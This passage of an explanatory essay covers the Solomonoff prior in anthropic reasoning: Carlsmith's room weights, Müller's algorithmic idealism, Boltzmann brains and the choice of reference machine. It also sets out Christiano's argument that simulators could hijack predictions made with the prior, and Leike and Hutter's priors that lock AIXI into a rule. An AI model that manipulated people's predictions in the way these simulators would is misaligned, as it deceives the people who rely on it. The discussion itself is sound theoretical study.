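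A room's weight falls exponentially with the number of binary digits in its room number. Carlsmith describes it as falling exponentially with the room number itself, but the number of digits grows only logarithmically, so the weight of room k falls roughly as 1/k^1.58, where 1.58 is log₂ 3. Room 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits, so room 1 has 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion, times its weight. If each room had a third of the weight of the previous one, that ratio would have more than 477,000 decimal digits. The weight falls only when the number of binary digits increases, so rooms 8 to 15 all have the same weight and room 16 has a third as much.

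### Infinitely many rooms

Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether there are a million rooms or infinitely many. Someone who accepts SIA becomes certain that there are infinitely many, but then cannot divide the probability equally among them. Reducing Suffering also points out that infinities come in different sizes and that SIA would favour the largest, but there is no largest infinity.

Carlsmith's weights avoid both problems. The first 2²⁰ − 1 rooms, slightly more than a million, have a total weight of 1 − (2/3)²⁰, or about 99.97%, and the first million have the same total to two decimal places. If the programs for the two worlds are equally long, the infinite world is therefore only about 1.0003 times as likely as the finite one. Kraft's inequality already limits how much extra copies can add, but the limit in this example is far tighter.

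The weights can also compare infinite worlds. If every room in an infinite row has an occupant, the occupants' total weight is 1. If only the odd-numbered rooms have occupants, the total is 2/3, and if only the even-numbered rooms do, it is 1/3. SIA can't compare these worlds unless one adds a rule for comparing infinite populations. The prior gives a definite answer, but a strange one. The last two worlds differ only by an extra empty room at the start of the row, yet the world with occupants in the odd-numbered rooms is twice as likely.

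### Betting on the room number

Unequal weights have a cost when people act on them. Carlsmith imagines that God wakes you once in room 1 and once in room 2, and that neither time do you remember any other awakening. The number 2 has one more binary digit than the number 1, so the odds are 3 to 1 and you are 75% confident of being in room 1. Each time you wake, someone offers you a deal that pays $30 if you are in room 1 and costs $70 if you are in room 2. Its expected value is

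0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5

so you accept. But you wake in both rooms and accept both times, which leaves you $40 poorer. If God repeats the experiment, you lose another $40 each time.

If the rooms and your experiences stayed the same but the doors were numbered 0 and 1, both numbers would have one digit, so you would be 50% confident of each room. The deal would then have an expected value of −$20, and you would turn it down.

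A defender could reply that, in Carlsmith's example, each awakening cares only about its own winnings, and the one in room 1 does gain $30. That answers the charge of irrational betting, but it doesn't make the 75% credible. After a hundred repetitions, there have been a hundred awakenings in each room, and Carlsmith says he wouldn't expect to walk out and find that he had been in room 1 three times out of four. Some advocates respond by treating the weights as degrees of care for different people, but then the weights are no longer probabilities of being in each room.

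Carlsmith admits that door numbers are a caricature, because the shortest locators probably don't use them. But a person might also be easier to locate because they are unusually tall or standing next to a large sign. Reducing Suffering gives the example that you would be more likely to be George Washington, the first US president, than an obscure enslaved child born around the same time. One reply is that "president" is too complicated a concept to appear in a short locator. But if locators use a numbered list of people instead, person 1,000,000,000 would probably get more weight than person 1,842,017,023, because a billion is easier to specify.

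### How much inequality does infinity require?

Defenders of unequal weights can argue that infinite worlds require them. No uniform distribution exists over infinitely many rooms, so anyone who wants ordinary probabilities has to favour some rooms over others. The obvious reply is that this doesn't apply to two rooms, so one could give each a probability of 1/2 and keep the unequal weights for infinite worlds.

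Carlsmith considers that solution ad hoc. To compare room 1 with room 2, you would need to know whether the row of rooms ever ends, however far away the end might be. As the row got longer, the probability of being in room 1 would shrink towards zero, but in an infinite row it would jump back to 1/3.

This is awkward, but an infinite row doesn't justify odds of 3 to 1 between the first two rooms either. It only requires the weights to fall eventually. One could give each of the first million rooms a probability of one in two million and divide the remaining half among the later rooms. Everyone in the first million rooms would then have the same weight, whether or not the row ended. The steep drop from room 1 to room 2 comes from this particular machine and this kind of locator.

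Making the weights more equal also has the drawback of favoring populous worlds more strongly. If the first n rooms have equal weights, a world in which all n are occupied gets n times the weight of a world in which only one of them is, exactly as under SIA. Under the three-symbol rule, room 1 has a third of the total weight, so adding occupied rooms can make a world at most three times as likely as one in which only room 1 is occupied. With a million equally weighted rooms, as in the scheme above, the limit rises to two million.

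Carlsmith sees this as a dilemma for people who hope the prior will avoid the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion. If the observers in that case live in numbered rooms, the three-symbol rule favours the more populous theory by only about one part in a hundred trillion, but it gives the observers very unequal weights. Giving them equal weights would restore the philosopher's odds of a trillion to one.

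Padding every room number to the same length avoids the dilemma in finite worlds, but it also gives the answer 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty, and no fixed length is enough for an infinite row. People who use the prior also can't choose which locators to use, because the reference machine determines which ones are short.

Someone who doesn't know which locators are short could still give equal probabilities to the people within one finite world, having no reason to think the prior favours any particular one. Carlsmith thinks this is reasonable, but it doesn't help with comparing worlds. In one of his examples, God creates ten people if a coin lands heads and ninety if it lands tails, and their rooms differ in their prime numbers, the sizes of their hats and the songs of their pigeons. SIA gives heads a probability of 1/10 and SSA gives it 1/2. Carlsmith can't tell what probability the Solomonoff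 prior gives, because the shortest locator might depend on any of these details or on something else.

### People who make themselves easy to locate

The people in these examples can't change the lengths of their locators. In a 2016 blog post, Christiano considered worlds whose inhabitants could. He argued that if you use the Solomonoff prior to make an important decision, the prior may imply that such people are producing your observations. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu 2020) explains the argument in more detail.

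The prior ignores how long programs take to run. A short program can generate a simple world and keep it going until intelligent life evolves. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Xu estimates that a program would need about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, to specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction to output one cell at regular intervals. Xu allows that the true figure could be as high as 1,000 bytes.

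The inhabitants might discover that their world has simple laws and realise that people elsewhere could be using the Solomonoff prior. They could then simulate other universes, look for someone who is about to use the prior to make an important decision, and copy that person's observations into the cells that are easiest for a program to read. A program that generates the simulators' world and reads those cells would output the person's data. The ordinary program for the same data needs a complicated locator to find the person in their own world. In terms of Carlsmith's rooms, the simulators copy the contents of a room with a very long number into room 1.

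If the simulators' program is shorter than the ordinary one, it gets more weight. The simulators could reproduce the person's observations until the decision and then change what comes next, so that the person's predictions serve the simulators' aims. Making a program change its behaviour like this would normally take extra code. Here the simulators, who live inside the world the program computes, decide to make the change themselves, so the program doesn't get any longer.

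### Which program is shorter?

The answer depends on how many people the simulators want to imitate. Suppose that their world and the instruction for reading it take s bits, that there is a probability of 2^(−t) that they attempt this at all, and that they divide their effort equally among N people. Their program then outweighs the ordinary one if

s + t + log₂ N < |w| + |ℓ|

where |w| and |ℓ| are the lengths of the world and locator parts of the ordinary program. This leaves out chance events in the person's data, which cost both programs the same number of bits.

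If s is 128 and the simulators have a one in a thousand chance of trying, s + t is about 138. Even Hutter's lower guess for our laws of physics was 16,000 bits, so the simulators seem to have an enormous advantage. But N could also be enormous, because there may be vastly many other universes with laws as complicated as ours. Christiano thinks log₂ N is small. The condition is equivalent to requiring that, of all the bit strings as long as the ordinary program, fewer than one in 2¹³⁸ produce the data of someone worth imitating.

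Xu gives some reasons to think few people would be worth imitating. The simulators would care only about universes where people use a reference machine on which the simulators' own world is simple, and Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes qualify. Perhaps one decision in a thousand would be important enough. Together these restrictions save the simulators about 30 to 40 bits, well short of 138. The rest would have to come from the difficulty of finding a person at all. Most random locators would point to empty space or extract nonsense, so this saving could well be large enough, but nobody has calculated it.

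Xu also compares the few bytes needed to specify the simulators' world with the megabyte or more of information in the decision-maker's data. This exaggerates the simulators' advantage, because the ordinary program is also far shorter than the data it prints.

### Objections to the simulator argument

One objection is that the simulators can't know which parts of their world a program will output, because nothing on the output tape affects the simulated world. Christiano replied that they don't need to know, since they can write the data in many places that would be easy to read. They succeed if the programs that read those places have more total weight than the programs that find the person in the ordinary world. The simplest instructions might start reading at the beginning of time, before anyone could control the output. But as Xu points out, the ordinary program also has to start reading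 at some late time, and programs can specify some very large numbers in only a few bits.

The regret bound gives limited protection. If the simulators make a false prediction that the person can check, their program no longer fits the data and loses all its weight. The prior's total extra loss can't exceed the length of the ordinary program, but that may be thousands of bits, enough to allow a disastrous error. Christiano suggests that the simulators could save their false predictions for important decisions, when people can't check the predictions in time. The bound doesn't help someone who only wants to know where they are, because both programs output the same data until the simulators change something.

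Different groups of simulators might also push a decision in opposite directions, cancelling out their effects. Xu replies that the simplest world whose simulators care about a given decision might have most of the influence over it. Even if the effects did cancel, the person's observations would still come from one of the groups.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, raises a more basic difficulty. The Solomonoff prior is incomputable, so people in a computable world can't calculate it or simulate anyone who does. They can simulate people who use a computable substitute, but a practical substitute would probably penalise slow programs, including any program that has to generate a whole universe before it prints anything useful. The simulators could therefore influence the real prior, but they couldn't work out what influence they wanted.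 They would have little effect on the substitutes they could understand.

A commenter replied that people can influence something without simulating it exactly. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how to win officials' trust without simulating the government. Christiano adds that people in a computable universe could be vulnerable even if they only used mathematics to estimate what the prior implies. That seems right, and anyone who tries to apply the prior to cosmology is making this kind of estimate. But the simulators might still be unable to predict such people's reasoning well enough to exploit it.

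Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes moving from scepticism to taking the argument more seriously. Wyeth's reason is that Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that the reasoner is part of the world it predicts. People know that whatever does their reasoning is a physical thing in their universe, but the prior gives no extra weight to programs in which this is true. Wyeth still has many reservations. A commenter on the post remains unconvinced and expects the argument to fail if anyone tries to formalise it.

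Even if the argument succeeds, it wouldn't apply to most people. Simulators have no reason to imitate a farmer who has never heard of the Solomonoff prior, so the ordinary program could still be the best explanation of the farmer's experiences. But a neighbour who was about to use the prior to make a major decision might have to conclude that simulators were producing the neighbour's experiences, even though both had always lived in the same village.

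## Predicting from the observer's own state, and Boltzmann brains

UDASSA assigns a weight to every observer-moment, but people usually want to know what they will experience next. Wei Dai put this objection to Christiano with an example. Suppose someone copies you at noon and copies the copy at one o'clock, so that by two o'clock three people remember being you. If each copying gives the person copied an even chance of becoming the new copy, your chance of still being the original is 1/2, because the second copying doesn't involve the original. If you are equally likely to be any of the three people at two o'clock, it is 1/3. UDASSA gives each of the three a weight but has no rule for connecting any of them to you at noon. Dai thought that a strict supporter of UDASSA would have to deny that anyone remains themselves or becomes their copy.

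### A law for what comes next

The physicist Markus Müller makes Dai's question the foundation of a theory, which he first set out in *Law without law* (Müller 2018) and now calls algorithmic idealism. Part of his motivation is that physics sometimes leaves the question open. For example, a dying patient might pay a company to scan their brain and simulate it. Someone who knew every physical fact about the scan and the computer still couldn't tell the patient whether to expect to wake up in the simulation. Asking the simulated person whether this had happened wouldn't help, because they would remember the deathbed and say yes either way. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (Jones and Müller 2024) argues that the same gap lies behind several puzzles in physics and philosophy.

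Müller fills the gap with two postulates, which he explains in *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller 2024). The first is that an observer at a given moment is nothing more than a "self state", an abstract pattern that includes all their experiences and memories, conscious or not. The second is that the chance of moving from one self state to another is the probability a universal method of induction would assign to that step.

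In the simplest version, the bit model, a self state is a finite string of bits x, and the next state is either x0 or x1. The chance that the next bit is b is

P(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

This is the ordinary Solomonoff prediction, rescaled so that the two chances add up to 1, but Müller interprets it differently. A Solomonoff reasoner uses the formula to guess what an unknown world will do, whereas in Müller's theory the formula is itself the law that determines how likely each bit is, and there is no world behind the bits. The observer doesn't have to know the law or be able to calculate anything. Müller counts a claim as a prediction only if it holds for every reference machine, so the theory yields some predictions about long strings but no exact odds for short ones.

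### How a world is meant to appear

A theory that doesn't start by assuming a world has to explain why people seem to live in one with simple laws. Müller's explanation reverses the setup of the convergence theorem, which supposes that a computable source generates the data and M predicts them. He supposes instead that the data follow the rescaled version of M. He then shows that, for every computable μ, the observer's chances will approach those of μ with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ.

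This follows from dominance. M gives every string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it, and rescaling can only increase the probabilities M gives, so the same inequality holds for any set of infinite sequences. The set of sequences on which the predictions converge has probability 1 under μ, so it has probability at least 2^(−K(μ)) under the rescaled M.

Once the chances have settled near μ, the observer's experiences unfold as if a program for μ were producing them. Such a program can have two parts, a world and a locator. The observer can then explain a pain in the foot by a falling brick, although Müller regards the brick's world as a convenient fiction and doesn't think any machine is running it.

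Müller also expects the fictional world to have a simple beginning, because a short program can't specify a complicated one. Few states have short descriptions, so a computation that keeps reaching new states must eventually reach complex ones. He treats complexity as a form of entropy, physicists' measure of disorder, and concludes that most observers should see what looks like a universe that started out orderly and became less so.

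The theorem guarantees less than this picture suggests. If μ needs a program of 1,000 bits, the guaranteed probability is only 2^(−1000). This probability is higher for simpler worlds, but the theorem does not show that an observer will probably end up in some computable world. When Müller derives further results in *Law without law*, he assumes that this happens.

Christiano's proposal can be read in a similar, solipsist way, since it includes a universe only as part of the shortest description of an experience. But he applies the prior to whole experiences rather than to the step from one experience to the next, so Dai's objection affects Christiano's theory but not Müller's.

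### Other people and copies

Müller denies that his theory is solipsist. If your apparent world contains a friend, Bob, its laws give probabilities for what his brain will do next, while Müller's law gives probabilities for what someone in Bob's self state will experience next. The theory doesn't assume that the two agree, as most people would, but a theorem in the bit model shows that they converge as Bob learns more. They are close once Bob's state is much more complex than the shortest program for predicting him within your world. A friend with a normal stock of memories should therefore share your world.

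Müller accepts that what an observer should expect to experience can differ from what others see happen to that observer. Suppose you simulate a simple world and, without warning, put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to the house of an inhabitant, Charlie. On your screen, you will see Charlie astonished. But nothing in Charlie's earlier state made the rabbit likely, so on Müller's theory someone in that state will most likely go on living in a world without it. By the same reasoning, switching the simulation off would leave Charlie's experiences almost unaffected. Many people would count this against the theory, and it's hard to see what observation could confirm it.

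The number of copies has no direct effect on anyone's chances either. Suppose someone duplicates Alice, shows the two copies different things, and repeats this with every copy until there are 2ⁿ people. Müller considers them all equally conscious, but Alice's chance of reaching a particular final state depends on how easy that state is to compute from her present one, so it need not be 1/2ⁿ.

In Dai's example, the answer depends on when the three people start to see different things. If each copying immediately leads to two different experiences, and neither is easier to predict, your chance of continuing as the original is about 1/2. If all three see the same things until two o'clock, they share one self state until then, and your chances depend on what each sees afterwards.

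Memory loss is more difficult for the theory to handle. In *Law without law*, Müller applies an earlier version of the theory to Sleeping Beauty, who is in the same state at every awakening. The chance that she will next learn that the coin landed heads is half the probability that this is her first awakening. Over many repetitions, two-thirds of all awakenings are first awakenings, so using that frequency would give 1/3. But Müller finds nothing in the theory that requires her to use it. The bit model can't represent the case, because its strings only grow and its observers never forget. He regards this as a defect and is working on a replacement.

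### What the chances are chances of

Müller debates the theory with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller 2026). They call the paper an adversarial collaboration, in which two people who disagree write together and try to agree on exactly where they differ. McQueen defends realism, the view that we all inhabit one physical world with its own laws, while Müller defends algorithmic idealism.

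McQueen's first objection is that the theory gives the chance that "you" will move from x to y without saying what you are. If a self is something over and above the states, it must jump from one state to another. Suppose surgeons separate the two halves of a patient's brain and each half lives on in its own body. The self would jump to one half and leave the other without a self, but no one could tell which half had it. Every self could even jump into the same state.

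If selves are just convenient ways of grouping states, something has to determine which states belong together. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who defended a view of this kind, could appeal to the continuity of bodies and minds in space and time. Müller's states aren't in space or time, and every possible successor of your present state exists. Grouping each state with its most probable successor doesn't work either, because then nothing improbable could ever happen to anyone.

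Müller replies that the theory doesn't need selves. Its basic question is "What will happen to me next?", and he doesn't try to define "me" in other terms. He compares this to quantum mechanics, which physicists use successfully although they disagree about what its probabilities mean. The comparison only partly supports him, because physicists can repeat a quantum experiment and compare the frequencies with the predictions, but nobody but Alice can check what happened from her point of view. McQueen and Müller acknowledge this difference and agree that what the theory's probabilities mean needs more work.

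### The argument from counting

Both authors treat Boltzmann brains as the main test of the theory. A Boltzmann brain is a short-lived observer produced by a random fluctuation of matter, with false memories of, for example, a life on Earth. If the universe lasts long enough and keeps fluctuating, some of these brains will form, and in some cosmological models they vastly outnumber ordinary ones.

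The argument from counting adds a principle of indifference. Some of the fluctuations are in exactly your state, so nothing you can observe now distinguishes you from them. If you give equal probability to everyone in that state, you should be nearly certain that you are a Boltzmann brain, and you should expect your surroundings to turn into hot, disordered radiation at any moment.

The physicist Sean Carroll points out that this conclusion undermines itself. If you are a Boltzmann brain, your memories of physics are false, including those of the evidence for the model that predicted all those brains. He calls such a belief cognitively unstable. Some cosmologists therefore reject any model in which most observers are Boltzmann brains, even if it fits all the data.

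### A prior with no bias

Ebtekar and colleagues think the problem lies with the prior rather than with cosmology. They argue that a reasoner without any inductive bias would have the expectations of a Boltzmann brain even in a universe without Boltzmann brains. Their argument has four stages, and they give the reasoner more to reason from at each one.

At the first stage, the reasoner knows nothing and considers all sequences of observations equally likely. Every continuation of the past is then equally likely too, by the no-free-lunch results. Hardly any continuations are orderly, so the reasoner should expect all order to vanish immediately.

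In the second case, the reasoner knows the laws of physics but not the state of the universe, and gives every possible state equal weight. The same distribution describes heat death, the final condition of maximum entropy. By the second law of thermodynamics, entropy doesn't decrease, so the reasoner's beliefs stay at maximum entropy forever. The reasoner can't make any useful inference about stars, even if the universe is full of them.

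The third stage lets the reasoner choose the laws, as long as they obey the second law. The obvious plan is to copy the state of the environment, e, into memory, m:

(m, e) → (e, e)

If m and e are one bit each, overwriting m with e turns four possible joint states into two, which lowers entropy and is therefore forbidden. Copying e into a blank memory is allowed, because (0, e) → (e, e) never merges two states. But to blank the memory, the reasoner has to move the memory's disorder into something more orderly, and a reasoner who gives all states equal weight has no reason to think any particular thing is orderly.

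Finally, the reasoner gets a 1 GB memory with known contents, mostly zeros. Measurement now works, but the reasoner's beliefs about the universe can never be more than 1 GB away from heat death, which is less than 10⁻¹³ joules per kelvin in physical units. At room temperature, that is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules of useful work, enough to lift a milligram by two thousandths of a millimetre. The reasoner could therefore never become confident that there was a sun.

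This shows convincingly that an unbiased prior leads to scepticism in any universe, but it doesn't fully answer the argument from counting. A cosmologist can use the usual biased prior to reason from telescope data to a model, and only then apply indifference, giving equal weight to all the observers in that model who share their evidence. Answering the cosmologist also requires a reason not to weight those observers equally.

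### Conditioning on the Big Bang and the present

*Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law* (Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst, 2025) focuses on which facts people take as given. In classical mechanics, the laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time. If you take only the present as given, and treat every detailed arrangement of matter that fits it as equally likely, entropy will probably be higher in the future. By the same reasoning, it was probably higher in the past, which would make your memories the product of a fluctuation. If you instead take as given that the universe began with very low entropy, an assumption called the past hypothesis, you get the ordinary second law.

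Wolpert and colleagues argue that the reasoning behind the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and the reasoning behind the second law both arbitrarily condition on a single moment, and that in this respect the hypothesis and the law are "equally legitimate (or not)". Ebtekar and colleagues interpret the paper as proposing to condition on two moments, the Big Bang and the present, and remaining as uncertain as possible about everything else.

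That would make our memories trustworthy, but Ebtekar and colleagues consider the prior unjustified because nobody can observe either snapshot directly. People infer the Big Bang from photographs, instrument readings and memories, and the question is whether to trust those. The paper may not have been meant as a solution, though. According to The Debrief's *Boltzmann brains*, a news article about the work, the paper leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and any resolution has to come from outside the mathematics, for instance from prior beliefs.

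Wolpert and colleagues object that it is circular to use the laws of physics to conclude that one is a Boltzmann brain, since such a brain could never have discovered those laws. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that their reasoner is given the laws, and that extra knowledge shouldn't make anyone's inferences worse.

### Weighting the continuations

Hutter and Müller both reply to the counting argument by weighting continuations by program length. In the bit model, where x is your present state, some strings for the next hundred bits describe ordinary life on Earth continuing, and others describe everything dissolving into radiation. Müller argues that the ordinary strings have a far greater total probability, however many Boltzmann brains the universe contains.

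Each noisy string is hard to compress, but there are a great many of them, so the chance of dissolving into noise depends on the total weight of all the programs that switch from ordinary life to noise. As with a 1 after a long run of zeros, a program that switches after n bits typically has about 1/n of the weight of the program that carries on. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so someone with thirty years of memories should put the chance of dissolving in the next second at very roughly one in a billion or less. This estimate doesn't depend on the number of Boltzmann brains.

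Your self state occurs in both ordinary brains and Boltzmann brains. Müller also rejects the question of which of these brains you are, which he thinks makes no more sense than asking whether the number five is the number of fingers on your left hand or on your right.

Realists can't accept that, but they can use the same weights as credences. They then have to admit that if there really are 10¹⁰⁰ Boltzmann brains in your state for every ordinary one, nearly everyone who reasons this way is mistaken. Carroll's point helps realists somewhat, since anyone who concluded that they were a Boltzmann brain would lose their evidence for those numbers.

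### Fluctuations with short locators

One objection is that a locator for Boltzmann brains might also be short. "Search the universe until you find a working brain" is a short instruction, and in a universe full of fluctuations it will always find one.

Müller grants in *Law without law* that such a locator could be about as short as one for a person on a planet. But he replies that it makes nearly all histories equally likely, whereas life on a planet makes orderly ones much more likely. Suppose your record is a million bits long and life on a planet leaves 400,000 of them to chance. The planet program gives your record a probability of 2^(−400,000), while the fluctuation program gives it about 2^(−1,000,000). Even if the fluctuation locator were 1,000 bits shorter, the planet program would have 2^(599,000) times the weight. A locator that searched only for fluctuations matching your own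 history would avoid this penalty, but Müller says it would have to contain that history and so be extremely long.

A shorter locator seems possible. It could follow you on the planet up to some moment and then jump to a fluctuation in the same state. It could copy your history from the simulated planet, so it would need only the time of the jump and some code for finding a match. This is a version of the program that switches to noise, and its disadvantage is a factor of about n, multiplied by a further factor for the length of the search code. Boltzmann continuations therefore remain improbable, but by a much smaller margin than 2^(599,000).

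### What a brain's state contains

McQueen's second objection concerns the state x, in which Müller includes unconscious information. In one of his examples, an insect walks towards the edge of a table, and its nervous system registers the edge although the insect isn't aware of it. This makes its fall predictable from its state. McQueen argues that the outer layers of a Boltzmann brain might register the surrounding chaos in the same way. The brain's disintegration would then be the predictable continuation, and Müller's law would make it likely. Leaving such information out of x just to avoid this result would be ad hoc.

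Müller replies that the parts of a system with nearly maximal entropy are almost uncorrelated, so most Boltzmann brains in a given state carry almost no information about their surroundings, consciously or unconsciously. This is a reasonable answer to an argument based on the number of Boltzmann brains, because it covers the great majority of them. But it doesn't exclude the rare states that contain a warning, and you can't inspect the unconscious part of your own state to check that yours isn't one of them.

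McQueen and Müller agree that this leaves a gap in the theory. Müller's law gives the chances for someone in a completely specified state, but people know only part of their state, and the theory doesn't yet include a rule for turning those chances into credences. Both keep their original positions. They conclude that the postulates can be kept but need more clarification, and they leave readers to decide whether Müller has met the objections.

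## The choice of reference machine when evidence is thin

Müller's theory doesn't need exact odds for short strings, but someone who wants a default prior needs starting odds now and has to get them from a particular machine.

Changing the reference machine can greatly change the odds between two hypotheses, despite the usual reassurance from the invariance theorem that any two universal machines agree about description lengths up to a constant. If a change of machine makes one hypothesis 50 bits shorter and leaves its rival's length unchanged, the odds between them change by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, even though 50 bits is only about six characters of text. If each machine can run the other's programs with a 50-bit interpreter, the theorem allows one hypothesis to become 50 bits shorter while the other becomes 50 bits longer, which changes the odds by a factor of about 10³⁰.

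### What data can wear down

If two reasoners use different machines and see the same data, Bayes' rule multiplies both sets of odds by the same likelihood ratio. The factor of 10¹⁵ between their odds never shrinks, but data can make it unimportant. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One reasoner starts with odds of 10¹⁵ to 1 that it is fair, and another starts with even odds. Each toss provides about 0.029 bits of evidence on average, so after about 1,700 tosses the first reasoner reaches even odds and the second is almost certain of the bias. After another 1,700, both are almost certain and make nearly the same predictions.

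As a rough figure, Carlsmith suggests that a person receives ten megabytes of data a second for thirty years, or about 7.6 × 10¹⁶ bits. If two hypotheses disagree about a small part of that data, it will outweigh a 50-bit head start in the prior. This isn't guaranteed, because the constant relating two arbitrary machines can be arbitrarily large, and Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that computable approximations to the prior don't always converge. Still, for most scientific questions, the amount of data is a reasonable answer to worries about the choice of machine.

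More evidence doesn't reduce the effect of the choice of machine when the hypotheses predict the same observations. In Bostrom's prison, cells 7 and 93 look identical from the inside. If the locator for cell 7 is 50 bits shorter than the one for cell 93 on one machine, and 50 bits longer on another, an inmate will be practically certain of being in cell 7 when using the first machine and in cell 93 when using the second. Looking at the walls for thirty years won't change either probability. The convergence theorem still holds, because the programs for both cells make the same predictions about what the inmate will see next.

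Later evidence settles many questions of location. If the guards will open the door tomorrow, the two hypotheses make different predictions about what the inmate will see, and the cell number will show which is right. An inmate who was wrong loses about 50 bits and then carries on predicting normally. However, any decision the inmate made before the door opened depended on the choice of machine.

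People can also learn from repeatedly finding out where they are. Suppose an experimenter copies you overnight, puts one copy in room 1 and the other in room 2, and tells each copy its room number in the morning. The copies keep their memories, and the experimenter copies each of them again the next night, and so on. After many nights, nearly all the resulting people remember a sequence of rooms that looks like tosses of a fair coin, with about as many mornings in one room as in the other and no obvious pattern. A fair coin is a computable source, so with enough nights nearly all of them will give each room a probability close to 1/2 for the next morning, even if their machine strongly favoured room 1 at the start.

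Evidence can accumulate about Boltzmann brains too. A hypothesis on which you had an even chance of dissolving in each second loses one bit of weight for every second you survive, so it would lose a 50-bit head start in under a minute. But a hypothesis on which you will dissolve one second from now has lost no weight, because it has predicted everything correctly so far.

### Machines made to order

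Müller shows in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* how easy it is to build a universal machine that gives a high probability to an arbitrary string. If s is the result of a million coin tosses, it almost certainly has no short program on an ordinary machine, so its probability there is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine could print s if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise run the ordinary machine on the remaining bits. This machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability of more than 1/2. The old programs for every other string still work with a 1 added in front.

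Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give a more general recipe. They study AIXI, an idealised decision-maker that Hutter defined. AIXI uses a version of the Solomonoff prior to predict the results of its actions, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. One of their lemmas states that mixing any hypothesis on the list into a universal prior produces another universal prior. In the simpler case of prediction without actions, where M is a Solomonoff prior and ρ is any hypothesis on the list, one can form

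M′(x) = 0.001 × M(x) + 0.999 × ρ(x)

This makes the prior practically arbitrary on sequences of any fixed length. For any length n, any table of fractions that add up to 1 can serve as probabilities for the 2ⁿ strings of that length. A program can contain a finite table, so some ρ on the list has exactly those probabilities. With that ρ, M′ differs from the table by at most 0.001 for any string, and replacing 0.001 with a smaller number reduces the difference. Dominance and the convergence theorem also hold for M′, but n can be larger than the number of observations anyone makes in a lifetime.

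Leike and Hutter point out a related gap in the guarantees for prediction. If a deterministic program generates the data, the length of the shortest such program limits the number of wrong predictions. For any number m, they construct a universal machine that has no programs of m bits or fewer. On such a machine, the first m predictions could all be wrong without exceeding the limit.

Another of Leike and Hutter's theorems concerns a hypothesis that the decision-maker never tests. They take a rule of conduct, such as "do nothing", and add to AIXI's prior a hypothesis that the world behaves normally while AIXI follows the rule, but that AIXI never receives any reward again once it breaks the rule. As long as AIXI obeys, this hypothesis predicts the same observations as the original prior, so its posterior weight stays equal to its prior weight. AIXI will risk breaking the rule only if it expects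 almost no reward from obeying. In one of their examples, AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but its prior makes it follow a rule that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random.

Nobody would choose these machines on purpose, but the theorems that favour the prior apply to them as much as to any others. Sterkenburg's point about the order of the choices explains why the theorems sound more reassuring than they are. If two machines, fixed in advance, give probabilities that differ by a factor of 2⁵⁰, the difference averages out to a factor of 32 per observation after ten observations, 1.41 after a hundred and 1.00003 after a million. The factor has no such limit if someone chooses the machine after seeing the data.

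People looking for a default prior are in that position, because they choose a machine after they already have their memories and whatever evidence bears on the question.

### Ten rooms or ninety

Carlsmith's coin toss shows how much can depend on the choice of reference machine. God creates ten identical people if the coin lands heads and ninety if it lands tails. In the heads world, the doors of their rooms are numbered with the first ten primes, from 2 on the left to 29 on the right. Each room also has a hat, with the hats getting larger from right to left. A pigeon on every second hat sings a Britney Spears song, and the third pigeon from the right will one day invent artificial general intelligence. The tails world follows a similar plan, except that the pigeons' neurons are twice as thick and made of gold. The people know the plan but can't see which room they are in.

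SIA gives heads a probability of 1/10 and SSA gives it 1/2. Given heads, both rules assign a probability of 1/10 to being the leftmost person.

For the Solomonoff prior, the results depend on how the shortest locators work. The table gives them for four kinds of locator, assuming that the two worlds have equally long programs and that only one kind of locator matters. The last two rows use Carlsmith's three-symbol machine, on which each extra binary digit divides a weight by 3.

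| How locators identify a person | Heads : tails | Probability of heads | Probability of being leftmost, given heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate locators, all equally long | 10 : 90 | 10% | 10% |
| Random choice among the people | 1 : 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Prime number on the door | 27 : 29 | 48% | 33% |
| Rank by hat size, smallest first | 270 : 337 | 44% | 1.7% |

The leftmost person gets more weight when locators use door numbers, because 2 is a short number, and less when they use hat sizes, because nine people have smaller hats. The shortest locator might instead find the pigeon that invents artificial general intelligence and pick the person nearest to it. If one kind of locator is ten bits shorter than the rest, it gets about a thousand times as much weight as each of them, so the full prior may be close to a single row of such a table rather than an average of all the rows.

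The worlds' programs may also differ in length. If the golden neurons take ten extra bits to describe, the weight of tails falls by a factor of 1,024, and heads has a probability of about 99% even if the locators are equally long. But the people know God's plan, so the shortest program for their data may have to include both outcomes, in which case specifying the result of the coin toss takes one bit either way. Every reference machine determines an answer, but nobody can say what it is.

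### A natural machine

People who apply the prior tend to imagine a familiar machine, such as a short Python interpreter, which excludes machines with a million random bits built in. This choice assumes that some machines are more natural than others, no matter which machine one uses to judge them. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) calls formally identifying natural machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest.

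One could call a machine natural only if it and some standard machine can each emulate the other with a short interpreter. Leike and Hutter object that this only shifts the problem to the choice of the standard machine. Their figures also suggest that the machine that keeps AIXI doing nothing would pass the test. The standard machine can emulate it with little more than a description of the rule, and "do nothing" is short. In the other direction, about ten bits are enough if AIXI obeys the rule whenever it expects at least a thousandth of the maximum reward. Requiring short interpreters therefore excludes a prejudice that takes a million bits to describe, but not a simple one.

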